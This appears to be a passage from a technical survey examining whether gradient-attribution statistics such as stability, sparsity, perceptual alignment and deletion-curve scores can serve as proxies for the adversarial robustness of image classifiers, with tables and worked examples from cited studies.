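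Suppose an attack turns an image $x$ of class $y$ into an image $x'$ that the network assigns to class $y'$. Let $D$ be the $\ell_1$ change in the map, averaged over these two classes. Boopathy and colleagues prove that

$$D(x, x') \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

where $f_y$ and $f_{y'}$ are the two logits. As with IG, completeness means that a logit can change only if its map does, and the attack must close the gap between the two logits. If the maps change by less than half the gap at every permitted input, no attack can succeed.

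The training method penalises the largest change in the maps within the attack budget. Finding that change takes an inner search much like PGD, and one variant, Int2, uses ordinary adversarial examples for it. The method is therefore closely related to adversarial training, although its classification loss uses only clean images. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, accuracy under 200-step PGD was 84.5% for Int2 and 89.0% for adversarial training. The same method with only the true class in the penalty had 12.5% accuracy, presumably because nothing then stops a wrong class's logit from rising. IG-Norm, an earlier regulariser that keeps IG stable for the true class, had 0.5%.

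On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Boopathy and colleagues report 29.0% accuracy under attack for Int2 and 17.0% for adversarial training. This baseline is weak. Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network kept 54.0% at the same budget, and the standard Wide ResNet that Boopathy and colleagues used had a clean accuracy of only 76.5%, compared with 95% for Noack and colleagues. The results from Boopathy and colleagues also come from only 200 test images, so each has a standard error of about three points. To check for gradient masking, they confirmed that accuracy falls as PGD gets a larger budget or more steps. This rules out the crudest cases but does not replace testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

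Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall’s Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, regularised IG itself. They added the term

$$\lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

to three existing forms of adversarial training, where $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked image. The stability column is Kendall's $\tau$ between the IG maps before and after an attack on the attribution, and PGD takes 20 steps at a budget of 0.3 for Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training.

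| Dataset and base method | IG stability, without → with | PGD accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | 0.15 → 0.38 | 74.69 → 76.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST, TRADES | 0.26 → 0.66 | 75.94 → 76.89 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.56 → 0.58 | 37.56 → 38.21 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.69 → 0.69 | 55.02 → 54.65 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 0.62 → 0.63 | 56.05 → 56.47 |

With TRADES on Fashion-MNIST, stability more than doubled and robust accuracy rose by one point. On CIFAR-10, neither changed much. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and a Carlini–Wagner variant, all of which use gradients.

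So little robustness followed because cosine similarity ignores the length of the maps, which means the completeness argument no longer applies. If an attack shrinks every IG score to a hundredth of its value, the cosine is still 1, but the logit has dropped almost to its baseline value. Wang and Kong make a similar point, and they combine the regulariser with an adversarial loss because the regulariser alone cannot protect the prediction.

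Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, train with a larger learning rate instead of adding a penalty. The larger rate steers stochastic gradient descent towards flatter regions of the loss. Under assumptions about training near convergence, they prove that this flatness in the weights leads to lower expected curvature with respect to the input, and so to steadier gradients. For a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the worst change in the gradient's direction fell from 0.61 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to about 2, and validation accuracy rose from 77% to 83%.

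The comparison covers only clean accuracy, attribution stability and training cost, so it shows that attributions became more stable but not that predictions became more robust. Lower curvature makes the first-order distance estimate more reliable, but the estimated distance can still be small. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same comparison scored 0.21, so its gradients were less stable than those of the network with the larger learning rate. Unless the larger learning rate also gave strong protection against attacks, ranking these two networks by stability would place the less robust one first. In an extreme case, replacing ReLU with a smoother function after training reduced the change in direction to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

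### Training on the proxy

These experiments are evidence that gradient statistics affect robustness, and the evidence is strongest for gradient size. Adding the gradient-size penalty to standard training raised ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to about 52%. But penalizing one statistic also changes others. In the Swin Transformer, the average $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient fell from 28.7 to 0.31, and the largest curvature of the loss fell from around a million to 0.79. High curvature can keep the decision boundary close to an input even when the gradient is small, so the smaller gradient may not explain the whole gain.

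A proxy only has to predict robustness in networks that someone else has trained, so it doesn't need a causal link to robustness. Training on the statistic can stop it from predicting robustness, because optimisation lowers the penalty in whatever way is easiest, and some ways leave the network as fragile as before.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues first tried to train networks to align the loss gradient with image edges, but the training did not converge. They then aligned the saliency map, which takes absolute values. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached a cosine similarity of 0.96 but kept only 2.80% accuracy under ten-step PGD, hardly better than the 1.04% of a standard network. Its gradients followed the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, which the absolute value hides. When they aligned the signed class gradient instead, similarity reached only 0.74 but accuracy under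 attack was 25.46%. Ranking the two networks by the alignment each was trained on would therefore favor the less robust one.

The gradient norm also fails as a proxy, but less badly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised and adversarially trained Swin Transformers have the same average $\ell_2$ gradient norm of 0.31 on validation images, although their robust accuracies are 51.58% and 56.12%, respectively. Their average curvature at the images is also nearly the same. But when an image is moved a short distance in the direction of an attack, the gradient grows faster in the penalised network. The researchers suggest that this network has overfitted to clean images. The average error of a linear approximation between random nearby points does distinguish the two networks, as it was more than twice as large for the penalised one.

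Penalising the gradient norm during training also makes the norm less useful for finding an individual model's bad predictions. Nearly all the clean images that the adversarially trained network misclassifies have large gradient norms, but many more of the clean images that the penalised network misclassifies have small ones. A filter that flags large gradients would miss those images.

Boopathy and colleagues report both map stability and PGD accuracy for ten MNIST networks, which allows a similar check for stability. At a budget of 0.3, the more stable network is also the more robust one in 28 of the 45 pairs, an agreement of 0.62. Of those 28 pairs, 24 include at least one of three fragile networks. Among the seven networks with robust accuracy of 79% or more, stability gives the correct order for only 4 of 21 pairs, because the four networks trained with the map penalty have the most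 stable maps and the lowest robust accuracy. Some of these accuracy gaps are small enough to be noise with 200 test images. At a budget of 0.4, larger than any used in training, the same four networks do much better and stability gives the correct order for 31 of the 35 untied pairs, although those accuracies were measured only with PGD.

Anyone who uses a gradient statistic to compare models therefore needs to know how each was trained. If a model's training loss included that statistic or a similar one, a good value shows mainly that the optimisation worked, and only an attack can test whether the model is also robust.

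## Gradient attributions in standard and adversarially trained networks

In the training experiments, researchers changed a network's gradients and then measured its robustness. In other studies, they first make a network robust, usually by adversarial training, and then examine its attributions. This can show which statistics tend to accompany robustness, but how useful those statistics are as proxies depends just as much on how often fragile networks also have them.

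### Sparser attributions

Linear models show why training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks should concentrate attributions on a few features. Suppose the loss is $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1), $w$ the weights and $g$ an increasing function. The worst attack moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which turns the loss into

$$g\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\big)$$

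Adversarial training therefore acts much like an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, which pushes small weights to zero. Chalasani and colleagues prove a version of this for single training steps. If a group of features is independent of the rest given the label, and its average association with the label is weaker than $\epsilon$, the expected step shrinks the group's weights, and shrinks them more when the association is weaker. In a one-layer model, sparse weights give sparse IG scores.

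They then tested whether deeper networks behave the same way. The table shows how much the Gini index of absolute IG scores rose above that of a normally trained model, and how many points clean accuracy fell. The comparison models were trained with an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty on their weights and no adversarial examples.

| Dataset | Adversarial training: Gini gain | Accuracy lost | $\ell_1$ penalty: Gini gain | Accuracy lost |
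|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

For the logistic regressions trained on the tabular datasets Mushroom and Spambase, the plain penalty produced almost the same sparsity as adversarial training. This sparsity may reflect real robustness, because an $\ell_\infty$ attacker exploits exactly the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights in a linear model. In the image networks, sparse weights had little effect on the sparsity of the attributions.

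The CIFAR-10 network lost only about half a point of clean accuracy, which suggests a small training budget. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) also found sparsity at small budgets. Its ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 at a range of $\ell_\infty$ budgets, had sparser gradients with a much lower $\ell_1$ norm even when their accuracy was nearly standard. One of the paper's two sparsity measures counts the gradient entries below a fixed threshold, so it rises whenever the whole gradient shrinks. The other, the Hoyer measure, does not depend on scale and also rose with the budget.

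Lunk and colleagues also extend the theory to two-layer ReLU networks, using a close variant of adversarial training in which the dataset and the network grow while the budget shrinks. In the limit, training minimises the average dual norm of the gradient plus a complexity term over the classifiers with the lowest expected loss. This favours sparse gradients under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the dual norm is $\ell_1$, but not under $\ell_2$ attacks. In their experiments, $\ell_2$ adversarial training did not raise the Hoyer measure. A network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks would thus score no higher on a sparsity proxy than a standard one.

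### Relative input and output stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation ought to change when the model's behaviour changes, so a measure of stability should take that behaviour into account. They define relative input stability (RIS) and relative output stability (ROS) as

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{a(x)-a(x')}{a(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\, c\right)}, \qquad \mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{a(x)-a(x')}{a(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p,\, c\right)}$$

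where $a$ is the attribution, $h$ the vector of logits and $c$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The divisions inside the norms run entry by entry. Despite the names, high values mean an unstable attribution. The maximum covers only neighbours $x'$ with the same predicted class, so any neighbour that fools the network drops out. That is reasonable when the aim is to judge explanations, but it removes the most direct evidence of fragility.

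The four-pixel model shows how RIS and ROS differ. Darkening the first pixel from 1 to 0.9 lowers the margin from 2.5 to 2.1 and the IG scores of the top pixels from 2 and 1 to 1.67 and 0.93. The relative changes in the scores, 16% and 7%, have a combined $\ell_2$ length of 0.18. The relative change in the input is 0.1, so this neighbour contributes 1.8 to RIS. With the margin as the only output, it contributes $0.18/0.4 = 0.45$ to ROS. (The black pixel gives zero divided by zero, which software has to skip or patch.) Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the RIS contribution unchanged but cuts the ROS contribution to 0.045, so a network can improve its ROS just by scaling up its logits.

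*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares three networks on each of three datasets: one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a smoothing block. The block blurs the network's internal feature maps after an early layer and adds the result back to the originals. Attribution figures are averages over 1,000 test images that all three networks classify correctly.

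| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Gini, gradient | Gini, IG | ROS, gradient | ROS, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
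| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette, standard | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| Imagenette, with smoothing | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training raised the Gini index on all three datasets, though only slightly on Imagenette, where the perturbation budget in training was 1/255. The stated budget for the other two datasets is 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. The 54.3% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 would be remarkably high at that budget, so the test attack was probably weaker or the pixel scale was different.

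Bhusal and colleagues measured stability to input changes with SSIM, a standard score for the structural similarity of images, instead of RIS. They added Gaussian noise to each image, kept the noisy copies that left the prediction unchanged, and compared the maps of the original and noisy images. The maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of standard networks on all three datasets, and smoothing reduced the change further. But ROS was higher after adversarial training in all six comparisons, which means less stability relative to the output. They describe this as a trade-off in which the maps become sparser and resist noise better but can still fluctuate when the logits hardly move.

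The standard network has the lowest ROS on every dataset, so treating low ROS as a sign of robustness would rank it first. Two features of the formula tend to raise a robust network's ROS even if its maps are steady. A robust network's logits respond less to a small change in the input, which shrinks the denominator. A sparse map also has many scores near zero, where even a tiny change is large relative to the score. For example, a score that goes from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a change of 10, while one that goes from 1 to 1.5 counts as 0.5. It is impossible to tell from the reported averages how much of the difference comes from these effects and how much from real instability.

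### The curvature argument

Bhusal and colleagues explain the input-side result with a one-layer model $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. Writing $s = \langle w, x\rangle$, the gradient is $H'(s)\,w$. Moving to a neighbour $x'$, with $s' = \langle w, x'\rangle$, changes it by

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| = |H'(s') - H'(s)|\,\|w\| \;\le\; \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

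The inequality uses two facts: $H'$ cannot change faster than its steepest slope, $\sup|H''|$, and $s$ cannot change by more than $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. For IG with baseline $b$, a similar calculation gives

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x') - \mathrm{IG}(x)\| \le \Big(\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-b\|\Big)\|x'-x\|$$

Small weights and low curvature therefore keep both attributions stable, and adversarial training tends to encourage these two properties. The gradient bound lacks the first term of the IG bound, so for a linear model the gradient bound is zero, while the IG bound still depends on the slope.

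The argument gives no reason to expect a better ROS. In this model every pixel's gradient changes by the same proportion, $(H'(s)-H'(s'))/H'(s)$, so the weights cancel. For small changes and $d$ pixels with nonzero weights, ROS in the $\ell_2$ norm comes to about

$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{|H''(s)|}{H'(s)^2}$$

Shrinking the weights lowers the bound on the absolute change but affects ROS only through $s$. Real networks are far more complicated, but the formula shows that the two kinds of stability can easily diverge.

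Stability can also change while robustness barely does. On Fashion-MNIST, the smoothing block reversed about two thirds of the rise in the gradient's ROS, while PGD accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. When Bhusal and colleagues replaced the Gaussian blur with a mean filter on Imagenette, ROS fell to 2.52, below the standard network's 2.74. Mehrpanah and colleagues, who stabilised gradients by raising the learning rate, also prove that the benefit often does not extend to maps built from a transformer's attention weights, so whether a network is judged stable can depend on the type of attribution.

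### Gradients and the nearest boundary

Wang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why robust networks have cleaner attributions. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, it is perpendicular to the boundary that the local linear piece would have if it extended forever, but the network may have no boundary there. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and $x'$ is the nearest point on a real boundary, then the gradient at $x$ differs from that boundary's normal vector by at most $\lambda\|x - x'\|$. Smoother networks should therefore have gradients that point at real boundaries.

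To test this, they compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the closest adversarial example that several strong attacks could find. They likewise compared IG from a black baseline with IG that uses the adversarial example as its baseline. The average $\ell_2$ distances for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet images were:

| Attribution | Standard | Trained at $\ell_2$, 3.0 | Trained at $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Trained at $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
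|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
| IG | 17.07 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.45 |

The drop is large, but these are raw distances between vectors, and adversarial training shortens gradients. If a network's gradients are ten times shorter, the distances are ten times smaller at the same angles. The angle between the two vectors would have been a better test. The distance also can't serve as a quick proxy for robustness, because computing it requires the nearest adversarial example.

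If the explanation is right, it weakens the case for gradient proxies in general, because the gradient is most informative about the boundary in networks that are already robust and least informative in the fragile networks that evaluators most need to identify. This fits the results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, where one-step and 20-step attacks roughly agreed only after the network had become robust.

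Networks can have clean gradients without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomized smoothing, which averages a base network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input so that robustness against $\ell_2$ attacks can be guaranteed. They altered images by up to 40 in $\ell_2$ distance to raise the score of a chosen class, using a standard network and a smoothed ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images, and judged the results by eye. The standard network's images looked like the originals with added grain, while the smoothed network's showed features of the chosen class, much as an adversarially trained network's do. Heavier smoothing tended to produce one coherent object, and lighter smoothing scattered fragments.

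Kaur and colleagues followed a gradient averaged over 20 noisy copies of the input, which is SmoothGrad applied to the base network. The pleasant-looking map describes the smoothed classifier, and the base network alone may still be easy to fool. An evaluator who uses SmoothGrad maps to measure an ordinary network's robustness is therefore in effect examining a different and probably more robust classifier.

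### Three regimes of robustness

If robust networks have better-aligned gradients, do gradients keep improving as networks become more robust? Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, find that they don't. Their explanation starts from the idea that real images occupy a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A small change to an image can run along the surface, towards other plausible images, or leave it. The gradient splits accordingly into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. For small random noise $u$, with off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$, a first-order expansion gives

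$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

If the output hardly responds to off-manifold noise, the left side is small, and the gradient must lie almost entirely along the manifold. Following the gradient then changes the image in a plausible way, which may be why such gradients look meaningful to people.

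A robustness penalty presses on both parts of the gradient equally. But the network needs the on-manifold part to tell the classes apart, so training can reduce the off-manifold part first at little cost. As the penalty grows, networks pass through three regimes:

| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Clean accuracy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high | high | high | low |
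| Bayes-aligned robustness | low | high | high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | low | low | drops steeply | falls again |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier possible with complete knowledge of how the data are generated. Srinivas and colleagues prove that this classifier's gradients lie on the part of the manifold that carries information about the class.

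Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment as the perceptual similarity between a network's gradient and the corresponding gradient from a diffusion model, using a metric that compares their representations in a small image network, whereas Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with increasing strengths of gradient penalty, randomized smoothing and $\ell_2$ adversarial training. Under all three methods, alignment rose and then fell as the strength increased. The same happened on ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, they used existing networks, none of which was excessively robust, and alignment only rose.

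If alignment peaks and then falls as robustness increases, it is hard to use as a proxy, because two networks with very different robustness can have the same alignment. For example, five networks in order of increasing robustness might have alignments of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Alignment orders every pair among the first three correctly and every pair among the last three wrongly. Over all five, it orders 6 of the 10 pairs correctly, barely better than chance. A validation study on mildly robust networks could therefore report a perfect score that doesn't indicate how well the proxy works on more robust ones.

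How much this matters depends on what "robust" means. The experiments vary the strength of robust training and measure the response to random noise, whereas robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so it must also fall once training becomes extreme. If alignment and robust accuracy peaked at the same training strength, alignment could still rank networks by robust accuracy, but they may not. Clean accuracy can show which side of the peak a network is on, but the proxy then depends on clean accuracy too.

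### Model robustness inside stability measures

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual stability measures confuse the weaknesses of an attribution method with those of the network. If two images look alike to a person but differ greatly to the network, an accurate explanation should differ too. In their CIFAR-10 example, the network misclassified about half the copies of an image with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06.

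Their alternative, output-similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average change in the attribution,

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\,\|a(x) - a(\tilde{x})\|_2$$

over inputs $\tilde{x}$ that lie close to $x$ and whose logit for the predicted class is within a set distance of the original. A small generative network produces these inputs. It needs fresh training for every image, about 46 seconds each for CIFAR-10, so OSR is no cheap statistic either.

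Kiourti and colleagues ranked attribution methods on pairs of networks, one well trained and one stopped after an epoch or two. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. Integrated gradients ranked last by ordinary sensitivity for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. The OSR ranking was the same for both.

The network's influence is a flaw when the goal is to choose an explanation method, but a robustness proxy keeps the method fixed and compares networks, so that influence is what the evaluator hopes to detect. This also changes how the ROS results should be read, because ROS divides by the change in the logits. OSR admits only inputs whose logit changes little. Both were designed to remove the network's own response, which also removes much of what a robustness proxy would need. Max-sensitivity and RIS refer only to the input, so they are more promising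 candidates. However, the experiment does not establish that they measure adversarial robustness, because the networks in each pair also differ in accuracy and length of training, and either difference could explain the change in ranking.

### Accuracy as a rival explanation

The same doubt applies to comparisons of standard and adversarially trained networks, including those based on deletion curves. Besides robustness, the two groups differ in clean accuracy and usually in confidence. Testing only on images that every network classifies correctly removes the difference in accuracy from the test set but leaves the difference in confidence, which can affect both ROS and the $\ell_1$ norm of IG.

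In the results of Bhusal and colleagues, the Gini index of the input gradient puts the three networks on each dataset in the correct order of PGD accuracy, so it ranks all nine pairs correctly. This is weak evidence for the Gini index as a proxy, because the network with the lower clean accuracy is also the more robust one in all nine pairs. Six of the pairs compare a standard network with an adversarially trained one. In the other three, the Gini values differ by 0.01 and the robust accuracies by at most 1.3 points, so the correct order there could easily be luck.

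The series of training budgets in Lunk and colleagues is a better design because it covers many degrees of robustness, and sparsity keeps rising as the budget grows. But clean accuracy falls at the same time, and the networks on each dataset share one architecture and one training method, as in the series of Etmann and colleagues. The series therefore does not show whether sparsity can rank robust networks of similar clean accuracy.

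## Deletion and insertion curves in standard and robust networks

Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than standard ones. A less confident network starts its deletion curve lower, so it tends to get a better (lower) deletion AUC regardless of the quality of its attributions.

### Twelve ImageNet networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared standard and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. They also tested two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which trains on both clean and attacked images. For each network they computed up to nine kinds of attribution map on 2,000 ImageNet images. Three kinds are gradient-based (the input gradient, IG and SHAP), two use class activation maps (CAM and GradCAM), and four measure how the output changes when the image is altered. The two versions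 of each architecture were tested on the same images, all of which both classify correctly, but the images differ between architectures. Each deletion step turned 448 pixels grey, and insertion started from an entirely grey image.

CAM does not work with two of the architectures, which leaves 43 comparisons between a standard network and its robust counterpart. In all 43, the robust network has the better deletion score and the standard network has the better insertion score. If robust networks simply had better attributions, they should have the better score on both metrics.

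The table gives averages over the eight attribution methods that work with every network. PGD accuracy is measured under a seven-step attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. The two ratio columns give each network's average score divided by its mean confidence.

| Network | Mean confidence | PGD accuracy, % | Deletion AUC | Deletion ÷ confidence | Insertion AUC | Insertion ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
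| AlexNet, standard | 0.79 | 0.2 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.582 | 0.74 |
| AlexNet, robust | 0.41 | 22.3 | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.333 | 0.81 |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.094 | 0.632 | 0.81 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.49 | 31.2 | 0.051 | 0.104 | 0.428 | 0.87 |
| MobileNet-v2, standard | 0.87 | 0.0 | 0.086 | 0.099 | 0.611 | 0.70 |
| MobileNet-v2, robust | 0.41 | 29.7 | 0.034 | 0.083 | 0.338 | 0.82 |
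| ResNet-50, standard | 0.89 | 0.4 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.727 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.56 | 36.1 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.496 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.780 | 0.87 |
| DenseNet-161, robust | 0.66 | 41.8 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 0.579 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp, 1 step | 0.91 | 69.0 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.778 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp, 5 steps | 0.90 | 73.6 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.796 | 0.88 |

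### The confidence confound

Nourelahi and colleagues suspected that confidence explained the contradiction. They found a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between mean confidence and mean deletion score across networks, and a correlation of 0.78 between confidence and deletion score across individual images.

The two ResNet-50 networks show how large the effect can be. Suppose their attributions are equally good, and both deletion curves fall in a straight line to zero when half the pixels are gone. The standard network starts at a confidence of 0.89, so the area under its curve is $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 \times 0.89 = 0.22$. The robust network starts at 0.56 and has an area of 0.14, which is the better deletion score. For insertion, where a higher area is better, the same difference in confidence favours the standard network. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either score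 to compare networks with dissimilar confidence.

The effect also occurs within a single network. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, applied deletion to one fixed pedestrian detector on two sets of driving footage. Deletion AUC correlated with the detection score before deletion at 0.70 on one set and 0.82 on the other.

### Does dividing by confidence cure it?

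Dividing by the starting probability fully corrects the scores in the triangle example, where both networks then get 0.25. In the real data, the same division gives the robust network the better insertion score in all five pairs, where before it had the worse one. It still has the better deletion score in four. With the input gradient alone, though, its deletion score is clearly better only for DenseNet-161.

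Division assumes that the two curves have the same shape apart from their height, which is unlikely, because probabilities are not proportional to margins. Consider a two-class network whose margin falls steadily as pixels disappear, by $k$ in total, until the probability is close to zero. If $p_0$ is the starting probability, the area is approximately

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p_0)}{k}$$

With $k = 10$, starting probabilities of 0.89 and 0.56 give areas of 0.22 and 0.08. Dividing by $p_0$ leaves 0.25 and 0.15, so the less confident network still looks much better although both margins fall equally fast. Under this assumption the right divisor is $-\ln(1-p_0)$. Dividing the averages in the table by it gives the standard network the better deletion score in four of the five pairs. This calculation is rough, because it uses mean confidences and a two-class formula for networks with 1,000 classes, but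 it shows that two reasonable corrections of the same data give opposite rankings.

Other normalisations have similar problems. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) rescales each network's mean curve by its own minimum and maximum, which is nearly the same as dividing by the starting value if the curve ends near zero. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) replaces the probability with the logit and divides by its starting value, but adding a constant to every logit changes this score without changing any prediction. For example, a logit that falls in a straight line from 10 to 2 gives a score of 0.6, and adding 10 to every logit raises the score to 0.8.

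Networks with equal confidence and perfect attributions can also get different scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs, all set to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other, so both outputs are 1. Removing the inputs in the ideal order lowers the output by an average of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second, because the second relies mostly on a single input. Networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks may get the same advantage from their sparser attributions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a related disadvantage of dense attribution maps for text, in which a little noise is enough to change how the words are ranked.

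Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score relative to the best and worst scores that any removal order could achieve for that model and input. On twelve language models, this often changed the ranking of models but seldom the ranking of attribution methods within a model. Their approximate search for these best and worst scores needs $BN^2$ forward passes for $N$ features, where $B$ is 5 for most of their datasets. With $B = 5$, an image divided into 112 groups of pixels would need about 63,000 passes, more than eight times the largest number that AutoAttack used in the measurements by Scionis and colleagues.

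Florez-Zela's simpler remedy is to compare only cases with similar starting scores. Dividing by the starting score had proved unstable for weak detections. After matching, the two sets of footage still differed in the middle of the score range. A standard and a robust network could be compared in the same way, but the matched images would mostly be ones on which the standard network is unusually unsure or the robust one unusually confident.

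### Localisation as a contrast

Nourelahi and colleagues also scored the maps without removing any pixels. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. A stricter test measures how well a box derived from the map overlaps the human-drawn one. Neither test uses the class probability, and their correlations with the deletion score were only −0.10 and −0.09.

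The robust networks did significantly better in pointing accuracy only with gradient-based attributions. For ResNet-50, the input gradient's pointing accuracy was 64.5% in the standard network and 86.2% in the robust one, while GradCAM scored 92.0% in both. But robust networks did better on deletion with every method, as one would expect if that advantage came from confidence.

Some attribution methods hide differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues compared attribution maps from a standard ResNet-50 with the input gradients of a robust one. When they replaced the standard network's gradient with guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals, the average structural similarity rose from 0.239 to 0.377, although neither network had changed. A proxy based on such filtered maps could therefore miss some of the difference between standard and robust networks.

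### EvalAttAI

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, avoid deletion altogether. They add a scaled copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image over and over,

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

and record how quickly accuracy falls. A steeper fall counts as a more faithful map. They tested six attribution methods on three networks: a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network that carries a mean and a covariance through every layer. The table ranks the methods on CIFAR-10, with the three networks in that order.

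| Attribution method | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 5, 6, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4, 1, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 3, 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 2, 1 | 6, 6, 5 | 4, 5, 5 |
| GradCAM | 6, 5, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 6 |

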